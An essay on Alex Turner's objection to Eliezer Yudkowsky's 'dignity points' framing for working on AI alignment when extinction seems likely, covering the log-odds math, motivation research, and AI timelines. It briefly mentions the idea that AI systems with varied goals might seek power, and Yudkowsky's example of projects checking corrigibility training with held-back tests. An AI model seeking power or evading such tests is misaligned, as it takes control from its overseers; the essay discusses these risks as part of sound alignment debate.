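# Alex Turner's case against "dignity points" as motivation in a probably doomed world

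## What Yudkowsky proposed: survival measured in dignity points

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "dignity points" in April 2022 as a unit of progress for people who expect artificial intelligence to wipe out humanity but want to keep working to prevent it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. He published the proposal on LessWrong, a discussion site he founded, under the title "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts there as TurnTrout and later joined Google DeepMind, accepted the bleak forecast for the sake of argument but rejected dignity as a goal.

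Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. In this debate, doom means human extinction or an equally final loss caused by AI, and P(doom) is its probability. The worry is about systems far more general than the chatbots of 2022. According to *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, the leading companies want AI that can do anything a human can.

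Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, found three claims in Yudkowsky's post. The first is that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. The second is that the right thing to do is to maximize the log odds of survival. The third is that the way to do this is to adopt a mindset called dying with dignity. Ladish assumed that the first two claims were right but still doubted the mindset, which sounded depressing to him.

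### How much of it was a joke

Yudkowsky published the post on April 1, and many readers could not tell what he believed. In a list of questions and answers, he asked whether it was all an April Fools' joke and replied that of course it was, or rather a preview of what he might need to say later if matters got that desperate.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, settled most of the questions about how seriously to take the post in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, both endorsed. The title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes. In the rest, Yudkowsky gave his honest view, described a way of thinking that he found motivating, and sincerely suggested that others who shared his pessimism try it. MIRI had not adopted a "strategy" of dying. Its research leadership mostly thought that humanity's chances were very low, but it had not given up, and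 it did not require staff to share either the forecast or the mindset. Bensinger had surveyed colleagues a year earlier, and the five who answered gave probabilities of doom of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers are too few to represent the whole staff, but they show that not everyone at MIRI put survival below 5%. MIRI also continued to work on the problem. Its 2024 strategy update described its work in 2021–2022 as looking for more promising plans, supporting some existing research, talking with others in the field and writing up its background views.

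Yudkowsky had also used the wording before the April post, which turned dignity into a unit of measurement. In a conversation that MIRI published in November 2021, someone asked him how he would redirect the field's researchers if he were dictator. He said he didn't know. He saw no way out through hard work alone, and thought the best preparation for some unknown miracle was probably "trying to die with more dignity". Later that month he used dignity as a rough scale for how badly an AI project might fail. Suppose a project trains its system to accept correction, and holds back a harder set of tests to check whether the training worked. Yudkowsky considered it undignified to train on those tests too, since they would then check nothing. He thought it worse to see the system fail them and proceed anyway, and worse still never to have thought of having such tests. In his account, all of these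 projects end in catastrophe, but some come closer than others to avoiding it.

### The flat end of the curve

Yudkowsky started from a problem of motivation. He pictured the chance of survival as a logistic success curve, an S-shaped line that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. He thought humanity was far down the flat part at the bottom, where a project can double the chance of survival without anyone feeling the difference, because the chance is still roughly 0%.

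Yudkowsky did not mean a literal zero, because doubling a zero chance would still leave zero. His post gave no figure, and readers guessed at values from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million. Bensinger took the zero to mean a chance so low that it is hard to know how low, and said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as small as one in a billion.

The remedy was to change the scale. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms in base 2, the unit is the bit:

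log odds = log₂( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

A dignity point is one bit added to humanity's log odds of survival. A project earns the log odds after it minus the log odds before it. For example, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% changes the odds from 1/99 to 2/98, which multiplies them by about 2.02. The base-2 logarithm of 2.02 is about 1.01, so the project earns about 1.01 dignity points.

| Chance of survival before | After | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
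|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 49.9 | about 10 |

On this scale the logistic curve becomes a straight line, and a step at the low end counts as much as a step in the middle. The bottom row shows the better reason to care about low-end steps, which is that the larger gains in probability come only after them. Someone who starts at 0.1% and gains one bit at a time goes to 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6% and then about 3% after five bits. The next five bits bring them to just over 50%, so nearly all the gain in probability comes in the second half.

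One commenter offered a model in which research adds bits at a steady rate. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research passes some threshold, and uncertainty about that quality follows a logistic distribution. Then work that raises the average quality by a fixed amount adds a fixed number of bits, wherever the threshold lies. But under a normal distribution, the same improvement would add more bits the further humanity was from the threshold. The steady rate is therefore a convenient assumption about how progress works, and nobody in the discussion offered evidence for it.

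Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked the unit, which lets optimists and pessimists agree about the size of an advance. He imagined a breakthrough that cuts his own estimate of doom from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano's estimate falls by ten percentage points and Yudkowsky's by only one, but the gains in bits are similar, at 1.17 and 1.01. Another commenter compared the situation to picking a combination lock in the dark. Learning one digit is worth 3.32 bits whether the lock has three dials or ten, so people who disagree about the number of dials can still agree on the value of a digit.

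### What dignity is for

The new goal's most obvious purpose is to be reachable. Humanity either survives or it doesn't, so under the old goal a person who expects extinction gets no credit for anything done along the way, whereas dignity can be earned by degrees. Daniel Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech written for a secular solstice gathering, quotes the examples in Yudkowsky's post, which start with very small amounts of dignity. It would look better on humanity's tombstone if somebody had heroically warned the managers of the fatal AI project and the managers had found reasonable-sounding grounds to go ahead. Failing that, it would be better if people had tried to build something that could produce such a warning, but had run out of time because of a trivial incompatibility in data formats. Humanity dies out in both cases, but a person can work toward either one without believing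 that the work will save anyone.

The comments were mixed on whether this motivates people. One reader wrote that learning how little anybody knew had finally persuaded them to work on alignment. Another said they were going drinking. A commenter called AI_WAIFU rejected the goal, saying it amounted to giving up. Bensinger advised trying different framings and keeping whichever worked.

Dignity is also meant to keep people honest about their situation. Yudkowsky warned against "comfortable improbabilities", unlikely assumptions that people adopt because they make their plans look workable. The reasoning usually runs "we are all dead anyway unless X, so let us assume X". One such assumption may be harmless, but three, each with a 20% chance of being true, leave a plan that applies in fewer than one world in a hundred, and its author ignores the rest. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*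 argues that changing one's beliefs to stay hopeful leads to bad predictions and then bad decisions, while changing one's goal from survival to dignity distorts choices less.

Yudkowsky did hope for a miracle, by which he meant an unexpected favourable development, something his own model of the problem had got wrong in humanity's favour. Nobody can say in advance what it will be, so he thought it foolish to bet everything on one specific version. People can instead build things that would help with many versions. His example from 2021 was a group of trustworthy people able to run sizeable machine learning projects without publishing the results. No such group seemed to exist, and almost any lucky break would probably require one. People who see a bad situation accurately are also more likely to notice such a break.

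The last purpose of dignity points is to discourage desperate acts. People who expect everyone to die may conclude that they can set ordinary ethics aside, and that a terrible plan with a 2% chance of working is better than no plan. When a commenter suggested such plans, Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was really to do the bad thing and then have almost everybody die anyway, even if it worked. He thinks such plans mostly hurt the people who are gathering resources and watching for a miracle, and so lower the odds of survival. *MIRI’s Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* gives a plainer version of the rule, which is to do nothing rash that is far outside normal conduct and looks bad to most people, because nobody can fully calculate the consequences.

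The formula contains no such rule. If a crime did add a bit to the log odds of survival, it would earn a dignity point. One commenter made roughly this argument, and said that people should break ethical rules whenever doing so offers even a one-in-100,000 improvement. The reply was that people who think they have found such a case are usually wrong, and often wrong about whether the act helps or hurts. That seems a sound reason for restraint, but it applies equally to someone who measures the chance of survival in plain percentages.

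### The coin flip

A commenter raised a more technical objection by taking the unit literally. Suppose humanity can have either a sure 0.5% chance of survival or a coin flip that gives a 1% chance on heads and a 0.1% chance on tails. The flip gives a better overall chance of survival, 0.55%. Measured in bits, however, a 1% chance has log odds of −6.63 and a 0.1% chance has log odds of −9.96, so the flip averages −8.30, which corresponds to a chance of about 0.32%. The sure 0.5% chance has higher log odds, −7.64. Anyone who maximizes average log odds will therefore turn down the flip and accept a lower chance that humanity survives.

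The commenter called this objective incoherent because it violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. When the only two final outcomes are survival and extinction, a person who satisfies the axioms and prefers survival must favour whatever makes it more probable. Whether the coin lands before or after someone does the accounting cannot matter to that person, but it does matter to someone maximising average log odds. If the coin has already landed and nobody has looked, the chance of survival is 0.55%, with log odds of −7.50. Looking will change the log odds to −6.63 or −9.96, lowering them by 0.80 bits on average. Someone chasing dignity points would therefore have a reason not to look, even though the proposal was meant to keep people facing reality.

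The trouble comes from averaging log odds across different possibilities. Taking the log odds of a single overall probability does no harm, because log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so both measures rank options the same way. The commenter conceded this for policies evaluated at one moment. But averaging is tempting, and another commenter pointed to a case where it would misdirect effort. Say a researcher gives 90% to a grim world where survival has a 0.1% chance and 10% to a milder one where it has a 30% chance. One project would add a bit, doubling the odds of survival, only in the grim world, and another would do the same only in the milder world. The grim-world project wins on expected dignity points, 0.9 to 0.1, but the milder-world project adds about 18 times as much to the overall probability of survival, because doubling the odds raises a 30% chance far more than a 0.1%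 chance. Choosing the milder-world project doesn't mean retreating into a comfortable improbability, as long as the 10% is an honest estimate.

Yudkowsky answered the coin-flip objection himself by comparing the pursuit of log odds to the way a sensible gambler stakes only part of a bankroll. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling all one's money and a 49% chance of losing it has a positive average return, but a gambler who takes it five times in a row has about a 3.5% chance of having anything left. Playing for proportional gains makes sense for people who expect more chances to make such gains, don't expect chances to gain a lot of probability at once, and will eventually reach diminishing returns. The objector was only partly satisfied, because people who really expect a run of future gains should already have counted them in today's probability. Still, the objector thought log odds could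 help improve a plan step by step, much as designers of game-playing programs reward clearing levels when the real aim is to win the game.

Yudkowsky's best defense of the proposal was to distinguish long-term from short-term aims. "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities," he wrote, but in the short term people chase dignity, at least until they are out of the bottom of the curve. On this reading, survival is still what matters, and dignity is an emotional reward that should draw a person, day by day, toward the choices that a long-run calculation would recommend. Yudkowsky added that the translation between the two has to be correct.

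## Why Turner rejects dignity as a goal

Turner replied on LessWrong later the same month, before he had seen how other alignment researchers reacted to Yudkowsky's post. Like Yudkowsky, he assumes that humanity will very probably fail to solve alignment in time, and he warns readers never to forget that nothing guarantees their survival. But he disagrees with Yudkowsky's advice to become emotionally invested in dignity instead of survival.

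Turner also limits his claim to people whose motivation works somewhat like his, calling dignity an unwise strategy "for people like me, at least". A reader who finds dignity helpful is therefore not a counterexample. This limit makes the claim modest but also hard to test, since nobody knows how many people are motivated the way Turner is.

### The mother in the vault

Turner starts from the premise that the goal people have in mind shapes which plans they look for and when they stop looking.

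Turner imagines that your mother is starving inside a locked vault. Professionals secured the door, you are no burglar, and she will probably die before you get it open. Someone advises you to look for dignified plans, meaning plans that would work if the installers happened to make a mistake, but not to get your hopes up about the door. Turner thinks this is a different search from looking for a way to get her out. You can try to get her out and still remember that you will probably fail, so you don't need a substitute goal to stay honest. He also thinks that looking for a way to get her out is more likely to turn up good plans, including the ones Yudkowsky would call dignified, which would make dignity a poor goal even by its own measure.

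Turner doesn't spell out how the two searches would differ, but it is easy to imagine. One person checks whether the hinges were badly fitted, finds them sound, and can feel that this was a creditable attempt. Another has to get the mother out, so they also ask who built the vault, whether a locksmith could come by morning, and whether food would fit through the air vent in the meantime. Food wouldn't open the door, but she is starving, and it would give them more time to free her. Getting food to her would also earn plenty of dignity points, but Turner claims that the first person is less likely to think of it, having already found something that satisfies the goal.

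### The first plan that comes to mind

Yudkowsky himself had explained years earlier why a search might stop too soon. In his October 2008 essay *Trying to Try*, he distinguished trying to flip a switch from trying to "try to flip" it. Someone trying to flip the switch looks for the plan most likely to work, while someone trying to try wants to have a plan that might work. The two sound alike because no plan is certain to work, and Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite itself ought to end up acting the same way in both cases. People don't, because having a plan satisfies them much sooner than success would, and along the way they drop the requirement that the plan be the best one.

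His example is a person who wants to try to make a million dollars and buys a lottery ticket. They had one dollar left after lunch, so the ticket was arguably the best use of the available resources. But people can count as "available" whatever small amount they feel like spending, and they can call their first plan the best because they can always invent a worse one to compare it with. Yudkowsky's remedy was to ask what needs to be done instead of "What can I do?". The answer might require three times the person's life savings, which they wouldn't discover by considering only the money they have on hand.

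Turner quotes the lottery passage against the new proposal, and it fits well. The essay's warning against being content to "maximize the probability of success using available resources" applies because adding to the log odds of survival is nearly the same goal in different units. Yudkowsky also sets the bar low. He asks people to help humanity die with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would, and promises that anyone who earns humanity a single point will personally die with a hundred. On those terms, someone could earn a point early and feel finished. Yudkowsky wrote that he was now trying a little less hard, partly because he had already earned a lot of dignity. His other reasons were that he had deliberately worn himself out when the chance of survival still looked closer to 50%, and that he thought effort mattered less now.

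The comparison with a lottery ticket is not entirely fair, though. A project earns dignity by changing humanity's odds of survival, regardless of how hard anyone tried, so a token effort earns almost nothing. But nobody can measure the points directly. People have to estimate their own, and those who would like to stop working have a motive to overestimate. It is harder for people to deceive themselves about whether humanity has survived.

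Some readers objected in 2008 that half-hearted trying is often sensible. One had failed to become a historian before succeeding as a mathematician, and thought an all-out effort at history would have been dumb. That is a fair point about careers, but it doesn't help Yudkowsky here, because a species that fails to survive can't move on to something else.

In a footnote, Turner says he thinks Yudkowsky's 2008 attitude is wise and healthy and his 2022 attitude is not. He adds that he isn't trying to catch Yudkowsky in a contradiction.

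### Do the two goals pick different plans?

An obvious objection is that Turner's dispute is only about wording. Dignity is measured in log odds of survival, so maximizing dignity and maximizing the chance of survival rank plans in the same order, unless someone averages across different possibilities. Yudkowsky made much the same point in his post. He answered the question of whether dying with dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight with "Don't be ridiculous," and asked how that would increase the log odds. Ladish, who also disliked the slogan, thought his own alternative involved exactly the same strategy.

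Turner knows the definition of dignity, since near the end of his post he describes dignified plans as the ones that maximize humanity's probability of survival. He says he won't waste his time searching for them. The 2008 essay helps explain this seemingly absurd position for someone who wants humanity to survive. Ranking plans requires a list of them, and Turner is talking about how people come up with that list. Two people might rank the same ten plans identically, even though one of them might have stopped looking after finding the third.

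Ruby, who posts on LessWrong, reviewed the exchange in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025) and argued that the searches differ only if you are bad at making dignified plans. In Ruby's view, someone who takes the definition seriously will ask what would most improve the mother's chances, and will look as hard as Turner does. Ruby finds that dignity basically works as a motive because it feels like something worth wanting. Turner's own post supports Ruby with an example in which thinking about dignity leads directly to a useful plan. Turner asks whether it wouldn't be undignified to have a breakthrough in alignment theory and too few people to develop it, as an argument for training researchers before anyone knows what they should work on.

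I expect Turner would answer that most people are bad at making dignified plans, since the 2008 essay warns about that. Ruby's reply therefore narrows the argument more than it refutes it. The remaining question is how people search, and neither of them offers evidence beyond their own experience.

Ruby also doubts that many people can be motivated by something they think is very unlikely to work. Ruby raised this about Ladish's slogan, "playing to your outs", and suspected that its followers really switch to the goal of playing as well as possible, which would be "dignity points by another name". The same suspicion applies to Turner, because an ordinary day's work doesn't save the world, so anyone who finds it rewarding is getting the reward from something short of survival.

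### Regret as a motive

Ruby's best evidence that a lesser goal can drive real effort is his response to his wife's cancer diagnosis. He did many things so that, if she died, he wouldn't look back and think of something he hadn't done that might have helped. She recovered, and was fine five years later. Ruby wasn't sure whether his attitude was a kind of dignity maximization, something closer to Turner's view, or neither.

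Ruby's goal resembles dignity in that a husband can reach it even if his wife dies. But it avoids the flaw in the lottery ticket example. The ticket buyer judges the effort by what they happened to have in their pocket that day, whereas Ruby imagined a later self who would know what else had been possible. Yudkowsky defended MIRI's work in similar terms, writing that it would have been much sadder to reach the end wondering whether a serious effort that nobody had made would have solved alignment.

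This seems to me a good answer to the claim that only the desire to win makes people work hard. But it is one person's memory of one illness, and cancer patients have doctors who know which treatments tend to help. Ruby also noticed that the motive doesn't fit extinction well, because nobody would be left to look back.

### When every plan looks like 0%

A commenter under Ladish's post accepted Turner's premise that the goal shapes the search, but drew the opposite conclusion. At very low odds, survival is a hard goal to search with, because each plan people consider seems to leave the chance at 0%, and they have no reason to prefer one to another. The commenter thought that people can sense differences in dignity even when they can't sense differences in the chance of survival. They might see three units of dignity in one plan and four in another, and choose the four. The commenter called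 this claim the crux, and agreed that the dignity framing makes little sense to anyone who rejects it.

If Turner's vault had the ten-dial combination lock from the comments on Yudkowsky's post, learning two digits would raise the chance of opening it with a single guess from one in ten billion to one in a hundred million. That still feels like nothing, but counting the digits you know shows that you have made progress.

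The commenter granted that a card player who knows which card would win the game should plan around drawing it, but favoured plans that were more like tidying up a program when you don't know where the bugs are. A reader of *Trying to Try* had similarly suggested in 2008 that when working backwards from the goal produces no plan, it may help to start from the present situation and see whether any way forward leads toward the goal.

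All of this depends on whether the plans that seem more dignified are also the ones that make survival more likely. The commenter saw the risk that they might not be, and said that dignity has to mean acting sanely and caring whether humanity survives, rather than avoiding a fuss or trying to look normal. Yudkowsky's ranking of AI projects by how they treat their held-back tests does seem to favor survival, because a project that keeps those tests separate is more likely to notice that its training has failed. His remarks about humanity's tombstone are less reassuring, because people who grade plans by how they would look on a tombstone could come to prefer a heroic warning that managers ignore to a dull one that they act on, even though the dull one would be worth far more. Nobody in the discussion showed how often people's sense of dignity favors the plan that makes survival more likely.

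### Changing goals or changing beliefs

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary from December 2022, accepts Turner's comparison between swapping survival for dignity and trying to try. It argues that the swap still distorts people's choices less than false hope does, because a false belief spreads to other beliefs through the inferences people draw from it. The summary also mentions a third option, changing one's own psychology. A comment under it compares people who change their goal to soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight to the last breath instead of telling themselves that a miracle will save them.

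A wrong goal can also damage beliefs. In the coin-flip objection, someone who maximizes average log odds has a reason not to look at the coin. The bigger problem with the summary as a reply to Turner is that he never asked anyone to believe that things will work out. He keeps the bleak forecast and the goal of survival, and wants to change how people feel while they work, which is a matter of psychology. The summary's author calls this the ideal option and recommends it to anyone who can manage it, but adds that the historical record suggests it is really hard. The two therefore disagree mainly about how many people can pursue a goal they expect to miss without giving up or fooling themselves. Turner's evidence that people can do this is mostly his own case.

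### What experiments on goals can add

Sports psychologists have compared somewhat similar goals. An outcome goal is about the result, such as winning a match. A performance goal sets a personal standard, such as beating one's best score, and a process goal concerns technique, such as keeping the elbow still during a throw. *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport* (2022) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 27 studies with 1,764 participants in total. Each study compared at least one type of goal with a control condition.

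The results seem to count against keeping one's eyes on the prize. Process goals improved performance by 1.36 standard deviations, a very large effect, and performance goals improved it by 0.44. The effects of outcome goals (0.09) and long-term goals (−0.08) did not differ significantly from zero. The evidence is mixed on the advice not to "try your best". People with goals did about half a standard deviation better than control groups given instructions such as "do your best". But the effects of specific goals (0.37) and non-specific goals (0.72) did not differ significantly from each other.

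The underlying studies were fairly weak. Twenty of the 27 were non-randomized, and many did not account for other explanations, such as people in the control group setting their own goals. Over half of the participants were novices, and 14 studies consisted of a single session.

Even if the figures are right, they support dignity points less than they may seem to, because adding a bit to humanity's log odds of survival is not a process goal. Nobody can simply decide to do it, the way a darts player can decide to keep an elbow still. The closest equivalent in alignment work would be a concrete task, such as running the held-back tests, which people could choose whether they were aiming at dignity or survival. The figures suggest that they would then do better to think about the tests than about the fate of the world.

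The 27 studies provide almost no evidence about Turner's premise, which concerns how people find plans. Participants already knew what to do, such as throw darts or putt golf balls, and could usually see how well they were doing. Alignment researchers in Turner's doomed world have to work out what to attempt, with a tiny chance of success, perhaps for ten years. Only four of the studies lasted at least five months or a competitive season.

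## Turner's alternative: separate feelings from the forecast and grow stronger

Because Turner keeps survival as the goal, he still faces Yudkowsky's original problem of how people can keep working on something they expect to fail. He answers that they should plan around the forecast, since nobody can find a plan that works while ignoring the danger, but that they don't have to be miserable about the odds while they carry the plans out.

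### No duty to act out a tragedy

Turner suspects that people take their cue from stories. When they learn that no happy ending is coming, they conclude that they are in a tragedy and start to act like characters in one. He imagines that the fellowship breaks up, its members go home dejected, and humanity then wastes a miracle when one arrives. "We do not live in a story," Turner objects. He argues that people can look at their situation and do whatever makes the most sense and makes them strongest and happiest.

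Turner asks which theorem about ideal agents implies he must be glum about a bleak future. In a footnote, he adds that feelings are not beliefs, so a person can feel good and strong without believing the future is rosy. He thinks of certain feelings as actions, though they are harder to control than most actions. On that view, it makes sense to ask whether gloom does any good.

The question about theorems resembles a line in Yudkowsky's April 2007 essay *Feeling Rational*. Arguing against the idea that rational people have no emotions, he wrote that he couldn't find any theorem of probability theory requiring him to appear ice-cold and expressionless. He called an emotion rational if it comes from correct beliefs or sound thinking, and irrational if it comes from a mistake. Someone who dreams that a dead brother is alive loses that happiness when they wake up and remember the truth, but no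 further truth would remove the sadness that follows. By this standard, people who correctly expect extinction are being rational when they grieve over it.

*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a collection of resources (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), contrasts the essay with posts that encourage people to separate their emotions from the probability of doom, as Turner's does. The two views are easier to reconcile than this contrast suggests. Yudkowsky objected to calm that depends on an error, such as staying calm as a hot iron approaches your face because you think it is cool. He didn't claim that anyone who knows the iron is hot has to panic. He even imagined an even-tempered person who finds their shoelaces tied together, doesn't get angry, and still sees the world just as accurately. Turner accepts the bleak odds, so his good mood doesn't depend on an error about them.

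*Rational feelings*, another LessWrong post, helps explain the remaining disagreement by distinguishing two ways to judge a feeling. If someone loses a job and feels happy, the happiness is wrong as a statement that things are going well, but it may be perfectly sensible as a behavior, as long as the person keeps looking for work. Yudkowsky was mostly judging feelings as statements, while Turner judges them as behavior. But a feeling counts as behavior only to the extent that a person can control it, and people disagree about how much control they have.

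*Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* supports Turner by arguing that sadness about a high P(doom) can make people worse at reducing it and tempt them to believe it is lower. One commenter replied that we can't decide what emotions to have. Another warned that people who avoid thinking about P(doom) because they don't want to be sad will end up working on things that don't reduce it. That warning is a serious one for Turner's readers, because anyone who has resolved to feel good has a reason not to look closely at bad news.

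By December 2025, Yudkowsky was saying something close to Turner's point about stories. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he calls going insane as the world ends a boring trope, and says that as the author of his own life he declines to write it. He thinks people do some foolish and dramatic things because they expect themselves to. But nerves directly cause the pain of a hand on a hot stove, and he allows that suffering may work the same way. This suggests a narrower and more believable version of Turner's claim, that people can refuse the tragic role even if they can't avoid grief. Yudkowsky expected that almost nobody could reproduce his methods, one of which is simply deciding to stay sane.

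### Ruby's objection

Ruby agreed with much of Turner's post but disliked its mood. In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, he called the post a pep talk and said it felt like "denial". He thought Turner was right about committing to what one values but had left out the somber acceptance that has to go with it. He advised anyone who shares Turner's attitude to hold off on the fight and take time to feel their estimate of doom.

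Ruby explained his method in a companion post, *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025). It is his version of acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of psychotherapy. He accepts his feelings but not the reality, which he wants to change. He compares his situation to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that he and everyone else have the illness too, including his baby daughter, who may not reach adolescence. He argues that people can tolerate almost any emotion and that fighting it makes it worse. When he stops fighting, the feelings of doom are more likely to recede for a while.

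Turner accepts changing a painful feeling by making one's beliefs more accurate or by changing the reality behind it. He rules out false beliefs and distractions that make a person worse at dealing with the cause. A gratitude journal is probably fine, because it sets good things beside the bad ones, but addictive video games are not. Once people have made room for their feelings, he thinks they should pursue whatever value is still available. Ruby calls enjoying good things now "harvesting" and preparing for later ones "sowing", and thinks people need some harvesting to be any good at sowing.

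"Denial" is an unfair description of Turner's beliefs, since he accepts the forecast. He also tells readers that it is OK to have a hard time and that he sometimes has one himself. But he has little to offer someone whose grief doesn't lift, and Ruby has more. By Ruby's standard, it is fine to still enjoy the work after looking hard at the forecast, but not to enjoy it because you have stopped looking, and it may be hard to tell which you are doing.

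### Against going home

Turner imagines that ten years are left. He thinks it would be an awful plan, though a natural one, to spend them with family and friends, working whatever job you like. He would feel like a lazy bum or a cornered animal, and if everyone working on alignment quit, they couldn't make use of a miracle when it came.

Turner's argument for staying uses instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to call for the same means. Alignment researchers mostly use this idea to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all seek power, but Turner applies it to people. Gathering resources, building up strength and developing yourself is useful in many situations, so good plans for a probably doomed world should look a lot like good plans for a hopeful one.

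Most of his proposals are for the community. He wants institutions with good incentives, and more people with management skills so that organizations like Redwood Research, which works on alignment, can expand. He admits he doesn't know how to bring this about. He also wants the community to do better than the rest of society at childcare and healthcare, for instance by sharing the fixed costs of traveling abroad for treatment. He hopes for better norms around events and dating, and praises Yudkowsky for funding a community matchmaker the year before. He would offer large cash prizes for ideas that top thinkers agree are valuable.

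Turner suggests listing the possible miracles by probability, working out what each would require, and training researchers accordingly, even while no line of research looks promising. Making that list is difficult if Yudkowsky is right that nobody can say in advance what the miracle will be. Probabilities alone also wouldn't determine how many researchers to train for each miracle, because a likely one might need five specialists and a less likely one fifty. The plan makes the most sense for skills that would help with many miracles.

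Turner complains that Yudkowsky has little to tell prospective researchers, probably because Yudkowsky is unsure what will help. Turner would first warn them that the situation is very bleak and that each of them is unlikely to save the world. If they still want to help, he thinks they should master deep learning and the science of intelligence, and practice thinking clearly and honestly, because a worthy alignment scheme may one day urgently require those skills. They could also try AI Safety Camp, or see whether Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, could use some help.

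Turner doesn't want guilt to drive any of this. For readers who feel they would be bad people if they didn't do more, he recommends *Replacing Guilt*, a series by Nate Soares. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody can fight at full strength all the time, and that people should save some effort for moments when the odds are closer to even. He wants growth that is fun and pushes his limits without wearing him out. He concedes that most people may not work this way.

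### How much time the argument needs

The convergence argument assumes that there is enough time left to benefit from investments. Suppose that three years of training would triple what a researcher gets done in a year. With ten years left, someone who trains first does 21 ordinary years of work in the remaining seven, against 10 for someone who starts at once. With four years left, training first yields 3 ordinary years of work and starting at once yields 4. The two options are equal with four and a half years left. With less time than that, the best choice in the doomed world differs from the best choice in the hopeful one.

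Turner's ten years would have run until 2032. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect events to move much faster. They all think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which was less than fourteen months away when they published. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for their shift was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it did historically.

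They wrote quickly and acknowledged that their modeling might contain errors. Predicting when superhuman researchers will arrive is also different from predicting extinction. But the date matters for training, because a newcomer who needs three years to become useful may find that AI is already doing the job.

Short courses are easier to justify. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, ran a 12-week program in the summer of 2026. Even if only a year remained, 12 weeks of training would make up for the lost time if it made people 30% more productive for the remaining 40 weeks. MATS also added an autumn program of about ten weeks as part of moving to three programs a year.

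The advice was better timed in 2022. Someone who followed it then would have had more than four years to learn and work before the new forecast appeared, and many people did join the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical research grew from 300 to 600, and other work on AI safety from 100 to 500. MATS has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, and reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. It started before Turner wrote, so he can't take credit for it. These figures show that training people on this scale was practical, but they don't measure how much closer anyone is to solving alignment.

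A short deadline can also call for a different kind of plan. Turner's list contains no political measures, but Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. People in a hopeful world with decades to spare would have much less reason to stop frontier development at once.

Convergence also doesn't apply to people who most value time with their families. Skills and resources are means to other things, but a parent who mainly wants to spend the remaining years with their children already has what they want, and every evening of study takes some of that time away. When Turner mentions feeling like a lazy bum, he is describing only himself. Ruby also believes that a good person doesn't quit and retire to the countryside, but he believes it because he can't rule out a miracle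 and the future could be astronomically good. That reason will persuade the parent only if they care enough about the distant future.

Ruby thinks people should sacrifice less of the present when survival is very unlikely than when the odds are moderate and their work makes more difference. Turner's remarks about saving effort suggest a similar view. People may therefore have reason to do the same kind of work in a doomed world as in a hopeful one, but for fewer hours. If only a year or two is left, the best of Turner's proposals are probably the friendships, events and childcare, since people benefit from them right away, though these are also the proposals most like the private life he rejected.

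### What Turner means by strength

Turner wants above all to become strong, by which he means good at the basics of thinking rather than well read or full of impressive skills. His model is Keltham, a character in Yudkowsky's online fiction *Mad Investor Chaos*, whose thinking seems as practiced as the punch of a monk who has trained for twelve years. Turner already knew the basic math of probability and how common biases feel from the inside, but early in 2022 something in the story made the math intuitive. Now, when he notices a strong belief, he asks where he got enough evidence to hold it that strongly.

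The rule behind this habit is the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a claim starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67%, which is a gain of three bits on the scale Yudkowsky used for dignity. Going from 1% to 99% takes a ratio of about 9,800, so a person who has become that sure of something they once found that unlikely should be able to point to a lot of evidence.

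A commenter tried Turner's new skill on two puzzles set on another world. In the first, he sees a giant 3.5 meters tall and a humanoid about 1.5 meters tall outside a building, both covered up but similar in shape, and has to estimate how likely they are to belong to the same species. In the second, he is on an endless plain and has to estimate his height above sea level. He expected to do well on the first after a few more sightings, by checking whether the heights fit one bell curve or several, but had no idea how to answer the second.

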